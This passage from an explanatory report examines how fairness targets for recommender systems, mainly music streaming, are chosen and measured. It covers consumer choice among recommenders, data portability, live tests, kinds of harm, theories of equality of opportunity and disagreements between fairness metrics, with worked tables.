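| Popular items' share of recommendations | 77.9% | 37.8% |
| Combined unfairness score | 0.2965 | −0.1467 |

Mainstream users lost 86 per cent of their recommendation quality, while the other users gained 12 per cent, so the gap between the two groups reversed and widened. Popular items went from far above the equal split to well below it. Rahmani and colleagues still count this as a 149 per cent improvement, because their score keeps the sign of each gap and treats any lower number as fairer. A service that looked only at the combined score would miss this extreme case of levelling down.

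### Letting consumers choose the algorithm

A platform could let consumers choose among recommenders run by different operators, instead of making one recommender meet a target for everybody. People who want niche work could pick a specialist system, and nobody else's list would have to change. McKinnie and Canel simulated this arrangement with horror fans, who benefited from being able to switch.

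Other consumers lost nothing. Their average utility was 0.413 with a single recommender and between 0.417 and 0.423 with a choice of two. The effect on film studios depended on what happened to a person's data when they switched:

| What happens to a user's data | Clicks for horror studios | Clicks for other studios |
|---|---|---|
| Only one recommender, no switching | 68 | 13,712 |
| The old recommender keeps it and the new one starts afresh | 286 | 12,719 |
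| The old recommender deletes it and the new one starts afresh | 298 | 15,320 |
| It moves with the user | 550 | 14,193 |
| Both recommenders can use it | 660 | 14,994 |

Horror studios gained most when the recommenders shared data, so data rules are part of provider fairness. A follow-up paper, *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, notes that European law already gives people a right to transfer their data. It used three datasets and found that the effects of such rules on consumers varied between algorithms. The horror simulation is also preliminary, because the researchers did not test whether its smaller differences were statistically significant.

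Choice avoids imposing a target on consumers, but it does not guarantee providers any particular share. Even with shared data, horror studios got only 4.2 per cent of clicks, although they were 6.9 per cent of the studios. Choice also works best for providers whose audience knows what it wants. A woman who makes ordinary pop music gains little from a specialist recommender unless listeners look for one that features women. McKinnie and Canel warn that some operators might instead build echo chambers that exclude providers altogether.

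### Whether past clicks are the right standard

Researchers estimated most of these losses from predictions or, as in the book re-ranking test, by checking whether the system recommends choices they have hidden from it. Suppose an ordinary list contains three tracks that the listener played but researchers hid, and re-ranking replaces one of them with a track she has never heard. The score falls by a third even if she would have loved the new track, because the data includes no response to it.

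Past exposure influences past plays, so a test based on those plays favours whatever the old system tended to show and may exaggerate how much a target harms consumers. Measuring the loss in predicted relevance can instead understate this harm. Naghiaei and colleagues note that many unpopular items have too few interactions to show whether users will like them. If the system overestimates how much people will like these items, a re-ranked list may score nearly as well as the original but disappoint the people who receive it.

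### What a live test would have to measure

Only a live test can show how people respond to recommendations they would not otherwise have received. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports one on Timee, a Japanese platform for one-off shifts. Workers mark types of job as favourites and receive a notification when an employer posts a matching shift. The usual recommender promoted jobs that workers were likely to mark, but many of these rarely had openings. The new recommender moved exposure towards jobs with unfilled places.

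For a month in early 2026, Timee used the new system in one prefecture, Aomori, and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate. With the new system, workers took more shifts, and the daily number of favourites stayed about the same. Each recommendation was also more likely to lead to a favourite, apparently because workers saw the same job less often. Moving exposure away from the most popular items didn't make recommendations worse here. However, Timee's aim was efficiency rather than fairness, and a comparison of two prefectures cannot rule out local causes. The result may also not apply to songs, which aren't scarce the way shifts are.

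Sekiya and colleagues compared whole regions because workers in the same area compete for the same jobs, so a change for some of them affects the rest. A music service has a similar problem if both halves of a test share artists and training data. It could split the artists as well as the listeners, but each listener would then have fewer artists to hear, which introduces a different error. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports that showing viewers posts from a smaller pool of creators by itself reduced engagement with new and little-seen posts. Brief views barely changed, while the number of people who finished a post fell most, so a test that counted only clicks could miss much of the harm. A fair comparison would also need catalogues of equal size in both halves.

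The service would therefore have to measure whether listeners finish, save and return to the tracks, and whether they keep using the service. It should also ask listeners how satisfied they are, since listening time reflects satisfaction imperfectly. It would need separate results for new listeners, groups with different tastes and the worst-served tenth of listeners, because an average could hide the losses that Greenwood and Seputis describe. The test should last long enough for people to get to know unfamiliar artists. It should also record whether extra exposure leads to extra listening, since otherwise listeners may get worse recommendations with little benefit to artists.

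The service should also decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. LinkedIn's test found no significant change in recruiters' messages, but this rules out only losses large enough for the test to detect. If a music service would accept a fall of at most 1 per cent in completed plays, but its test can detect only falls of 3 per cent or more, it could find no significant change even when the target had reduced plays by more than it would accept.

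## What the target is for, and how far the verdict depends on it

How much listeners should give up for a target depends on the harm it is meant to prevent, and people who defend different targets often have different harms in mind. Researchers commonly distinguish allocation harms from representational harms. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines an allocation harm as distributing resources, opportunities or status in line with an existing social hierarchy, and a representational harm as entrenching such a hierarchy. A music service can cause both, since female artists who get too little exposure lose income, and listeners who rarely hear women may conclude that few women make music.

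### A false picture of who makes music

If the harm is a false idea of who makes music, the natural target is each group's share of all artists. In the running example, group A has 30 per cent of the artists, so a list that gives them 16.1 per cent of the exposure makes them seem about half as common as they are.

It also seems to follow that each list matters, since a listener sees her own lists, not the service's average. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two calculations for systems that vary their results. The first measures the gap in each list and then averages the gaps, which suits a short session in which a person sees one list. The second averages the lists and then measures the gap, which suits a long session. If a service alternates between the original list and one that gives A 43.7 per cent, the first calculation gives a large gap and the second almost none.

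However, people rarely form beliefs from a single list. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes allocation harms as tied to particular decisions and representational harms as long-term processes that affect beliefs and attitudes. The right unit to assess may therefore be everything one listener hears over several months. If every listener gets both lists in turn, each gets a roughly accurate picture. If half always get one list and half the other, the service's average is the same but no listener gets an accurate picture. A single list matters most when someone looks only once, as a student searching for pictures of a "CEO" might.

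A service can meet a population target and still stereotype a group. For example, women could get their target of 30 per cent of every listener's exposure, but only as singers of love songs. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) cites a framework that lists stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and alienating social groups as representational harms. A group's share of exposure can reveal erasure, but not the other three. To address stereotypes, a service would need targets within genres and roles, and would have to count people whom listeners can identify. Few listeners know who wrote a song, so a target for songwriters would do little to correct listeners' stereotypes, even if it raised songwriters' income.

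### Lost income for comparable work

If the harm is that some artists earn less than others for equally good work, the comparison should be between tracks that suit the same listeners. Income depends on total plays, so an artist ranked low in one list can make up for it by ranking higher in another. These points favour a target based on relevance and applied over time.

This works well for tracks of equal relevance, which get equal exposure and therefore about equal plays. It works less well when relevance differs, for example when 60 per cent of the listeners who notice song X play it, but only 30 per cent of those who notice song Y do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* distinguishes exposure from impact, which is roughly exposure multiplied by relevance.

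| Aim | Exposure, X to Y | Plays, X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Plays in proportion to relevance | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Equal plays | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |

Someone who thinks artists should earn in proportion to how much listeners like their work should therefore want equal exposure for these two songs. This counterexample is serious because proportional exposure rewards relevance twice, once when the service ranks the songs and again when listeners choose between them.

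Averaging over time has limits too. An artist who gets no exposure for eleven months and a full year's share in December has the right average for the year, but she may have given up music by then. Exposure should be averaged over a period no longer than artists can wait for it.

### Past exclusion

If the harm is past exclusion, a target based on current artists, plays or relevance may preserve some of that exclusion. A corrective target, set above the excluded group's present share, is more suitable. The case for one is strongest when the group was excluded by being given too little exposure. If a service ranked women's songs too low for years, the women now have fewer followers and plays as a result, and extra exposure can help rebuild both.

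The case for a corrective target is weaker when the exclusion happened outside the service. Suppose few musicians in group A could afford lessons or studio time, and the 30 A artists on the service are the ones who managed to record anyway. A corrective target gives those 30 more exposure but doesn't help the people who never recorded. Grants for lessons would help them more directly.

Some complaints are about how a decision was made or explained, rather than about shares. An artist who disappears from recommendations without explanation may have a grievance even if her total exposure was right. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held workshops with employees from several departments of the lending site Kiva and found that comparing distributions could not capture everything the employees meant by fairness.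 They recommend organisational justice, a framework that covers how an organisation makes and explains decisions as well as who gets what.

### Two assumptions about merit

People who agree about the harm can still choose different targets because they interpret the data differently. Zehlike and colleagues explain this with a scheme by Friedler and colleagues, which separates people's true qualities, the measurements we have of them, and the decisions we make. In university admissions, the qualities might be intelligence and determination, the measurements might be grades and test scores, and the decision might be an applicant's place in the interview order. In music, the equivalents might be how much listeners would enjoy a track if they gave it a fair hearing, its plays and skips, and its position in the list.

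Nobody can observe the true qualities, so anyone setting a target has to assume how well the measurements reflect them. Friedler and colleagues describe two extremes:

- "What you see is what you get" assumes that the measurements are nearly accurate. Merit can then be taken at face value.
- "We are all equal" assumes that the groups do not differ in their true qualities, and attributes any measured difference to biased measurement.

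Suppose the job site's three men have an average relevance of 0.81 and its three women 0.54. The women's target is 40 per cent if the scores are taken as accurate and 50 per cent if the groups are assumed to be equal.

Assuming equality can also lower a disadvantaged group's target, depending on what is assumed to be equal. Suppose group A made 25 per cent of the tracks that appear to suit the listener in the running example, and that this is typical of other listeners. Suppose also that A made only 20 per cent of the tracks in the catalogue. If we assume that A's and B's tracks are equally good on average, A's target falls from 25 to 20 per cent. If we assume instead that the artists are equal, it rises to 30 per cent.

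Part of the disagreement can be tested. Zehlike and colleagues distinguish technical bias, such as the effect of an item's position in a list, from pre-existing bias, which comes from society. A service can measure technical bias by shuffling lists, but it cannot measure pre-existing bias that way.

Some gaps fit neither assumption. In 2015, white students averaged 534 out of 800 on the maths section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and Black students averaged 428. Taken at face value, the gap is a difference in readiness for university, while if the groups are assumed to be equal, it is an error in the test. But Zehlike and colleagues note that people often attribute the gap to racial and class inequalities early in life. On that view, the test may be measuring a real difference in preparation that should never have arisen, and the dispute is about what opportunities people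 should have had.

### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity requires an open competition in which the best-qualified person wins, however they became qualified. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) points out that this standard permits a hiring algorithm to ignore gender and apply the same educational requirement to everyone, even if prejudice has kept women out of higher education.

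The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic objection to the formal view of fairness in "The Idea of Equality" (1962). He imagined a society that honours warriors and recruits them only from wealthy families. It then opens the role to anyone who passes a test of strength, but the wealthy still win almost every place because the poor are undernourished. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) applies the example to algorithms. On the formal view, an algorithm that selects warriors only by features relevant to battle is fair.

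In *Bottlenecks* (2014), the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin describes an intermediate view, "formal-plus", which also requires that the test not favour people with irrelevant advantages. An admissions test that overestimates students who can afford coaching fails this requirement. Correcting play counts for an item's position in the list has a similar aim.

Substantive views ask whether people had a fair chance to become qualified in the first place. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. A simple formal version, with c and c′ standing for two sets of circumstances and e for effort, is:

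P(outcome | c, e) = P(outcome | c′, e)

Luck egalitarians, including Ronald Dworkin and John Roemer, want to remove the effects of all bad luck in people's circumstances. Since circumstances also affect how much effort people make, Roemer compares each person with others from the same background. Choosing the top tenth of each group this way would select three of the 30 artists in group A and seven of the 70 in group B, which matches the population target of 30 per cent for group A.

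Formal equality therefore supports a relevance target that uses the data as they are, and formal-plus supports one that uses corrected data. Substantive equality can support a population target or a corrective one. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that formal equality tends to reproduce injustice because it means judging people only as they are when the decision is made. The paper cites the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's test of historical disadvantage as an alternative. This test can identify which groups have a claim but does not determine how much exposure they should get.

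Researchers disagree about which metrics express which theories. Equalised odds requires a decision system to have the same error rates for each group. Zehlike and colleagues classify it as formal-plus, while *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) lists it among the metrics that express Rawls's substantive view. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that equal error rates do not capture substantive equality, and that if opportunities were truly equal, groups should receive equal outcomes, perhaps after allowing for legitimate differences.

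*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* also notes that Rawls's principle covers access to positions in society, not the distribution of all goods. A career in music is plausibly such a position, but a place in one listener's playlist is not. Anyone who uses Rawls to defend an exposure target therefore has to show that recommendations affect careers.

Fishkin defines a bottleneck as a narrow point that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A recommender that controls most listening in a country could be one. If musicians can also earn a living from concerts, radio and rival services, a small share on one service harms them less. *Algorithmic Pluralism* recommends easing severe bottlenecks and creating more kinds of opportunity, so the remedy might be to make artists less dependent on one service instead of changing that service's target.

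### One list under five targets

The table compares the ten-track list with each target. Group A's tracks are in positions 4 and 9. A's measured share is 16.1 per cent with logarithmic attention weights, 20 per cent by plain count and 6.5 per cent with weights that halve at each position.

| A's target | Where it comes from | Logarithmic weights | Plain count | Halving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
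| 50% | Equal shares, or A's share of society | 33.9 points short | 30 short | 43.5 short |
| 30% | Artists in the catalogue | 13.9 short | 10 short | 23.5 short |
| 25% | Tracks relevant to the listener | 8.9 short | 5 short | 18.5 short |
| 20% | Tracks in the catalogue | 3.9 short | Exactly met | 13.5 short |
| 15% | The listener's past plays | 1.1 over | 5 over | 8.5 short |

With logarithmic weights, the list falls short of four targets and slightly exceeds the fifth. The size of the shortfall also matters. A receives about four-fifths of its target share under the 20 per cent target, a gap that a modest reordering could close, but less than a third under equal shares.

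The list meets a rule of one slot in five, such as the German states' proposed quota, if we only count tracks. It also has one A track in each block of five. But both tracks are near the bottom of their block, so A gets less than a fifth of the attention. With halving weights, A's share of attention is even lower than its share of the listener's past plays. So the verdict depends on the attention weights as well as the target.

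The target can also change which of two systems looks fairer. The original list is closer to any target below 29.9 per cent for A, and the list that gives A 43.7 per cent is closer to any target above that. The original would therefore look fairer to a researcher using shares of relevant tracks, but not to one using equal shares. With the 30 per cent target, the two are almost tied, as the original is 13.9 points short and the other list is 13.7 points over.

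The choice of target doesn't always affect the verdict. Schumacher and colleagues point out that if every item is equally relevant, the relevance-based exposure metrics they studied give the same results as metrics that compare exposure per group member. The results differ only when the groups differ in average relevance, which is also when people are most likely to dispute the relevance data.

### What comparisons of metrics found

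In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), the published version of their preprint, Raj and Ekstrand again found that metrics often disagreed about which systems were fairer. They then varied the settings to see how much the results changed.

| Setting | Metrics most affected |
|---|---|
| List length | Metrics that use ratios, and one derived from FA\*IR; no effect on the search data |
| Attention weighting | Expected exposure loss and the realised utility ratio |
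| Chance that a user stops at each position | Almost all metrics |
| Chance that a user continues | The realised utility ratio |

The realised utility ratio compares the relevance each group delivers, adjusted for position, with the group's total relevance. It was extremely sensitive to the assumed chance that a person stops reading. An operator who doesn't know how far people read could therefore reach different conclusions from the same recommendations. Raj and Ekstrand favour attention-weighted shares for single lists and the expected-exposure metrics for several lists, partly because both handle more than two groups and uncertain group labels.

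The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the targets, because the metrics also differ in their weights and formulas. *Measuring Group Advantage* found that most metrics of parity between groups behave alike under shared assumptions, which suggests the formula may matter less once people agree on the aim. But metrics with different targets can also agree. In Raj and Ekstrand's preprint, the most consistent agreement was between expected exposure loss, which uses relevance, and attention-weighted shares with an equal-shares target. A cleaner test would change only the target and keep the systems, weights and distance the same.

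Theresia Rampisela's thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, shows that problems remain even when the target stays the same. It covers more than 29 measures of fairness for individual items, individual consumers and groups of consumers. It leaves out measures for groups of items because others have studied them extensively, so it does not directly compare targets such as 20 and 30 per cent.

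Some measures in the thesis gave nearly perfect scores to very unequal exposure, and others could not reach the end of their scale. Suppose a service has 1,000 songs but only 100 slots. Even if it spreads the slots as evenly as possible, 900 songs get nothing and the Gini index is 0.9, a poor score on a scale where 0 is perfect. Rampisela and her co-authors rescaled several measures so that the fairest achievable result scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. This makes a score easier to interpret but hides that most songs got no exposure, so a service should report both the original and rescaled scores.

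The thesis also tested measures that combine fairness and relevance in one score. Several barely changed when either did, and Rampisela recommends measuring the two separately. For consumer fairness, groups of users can look equal while the individuals in them fare very differently. In one hand-picked example, the Gini index for recommendation quality was 0.037 between two groups but 0.446 across their individual members.

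### Reporting results under several targets

A service could publish A's share beside all five targets instead of choosing one. If A had 10 per cent of exposure, it would fall below every target, and people with different ideas of fairness could agree that its share should rise. Publishing all five also makes it harder to pick the most flattering target afterwards. Someone who calls 16.1 per cent fair would have to defend using the listener's past plays as the standard.

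Many people seem to want more than one standard. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked people to choose metrics for judging an AI system. Ten participants used three metrics, eight used two and two used four.

However, the value of agreement across targets depends on which targets are chosen. A service could end that agreement by adding an implausible target of 5 per cent. A summary score similarly depends on how its parts are weighted. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index that combines, with equal weight, differences in the metrics' values and differences in how they rank the groups. The paper leaves the effect of other weights for later research.

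Reporting several targets also does not settle what the recommender should do, because A can have only one overall share of exposure. Minimising the average gap still amounts to choosing a single target. A service that minimises the average squared gap from the five targets is in effect aiming for their mean, 28 per cent, and one that minimises the average absolute gap is aiming for their median, 25 per cent. The mean would rise to 31.7 per cent if equal shares and A's share of society, both 50 per cent, were listed as separate targets, although nothing about the artists or listeners had changed.

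Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues give multiple metrics a more limited role. They identified a set that Kiva's employees can use to monitor the recommender and start discussions about how to configure it. A music service could use its five results in the same way, as long as someone then chose a target and explained which harm it was meant to prevent.
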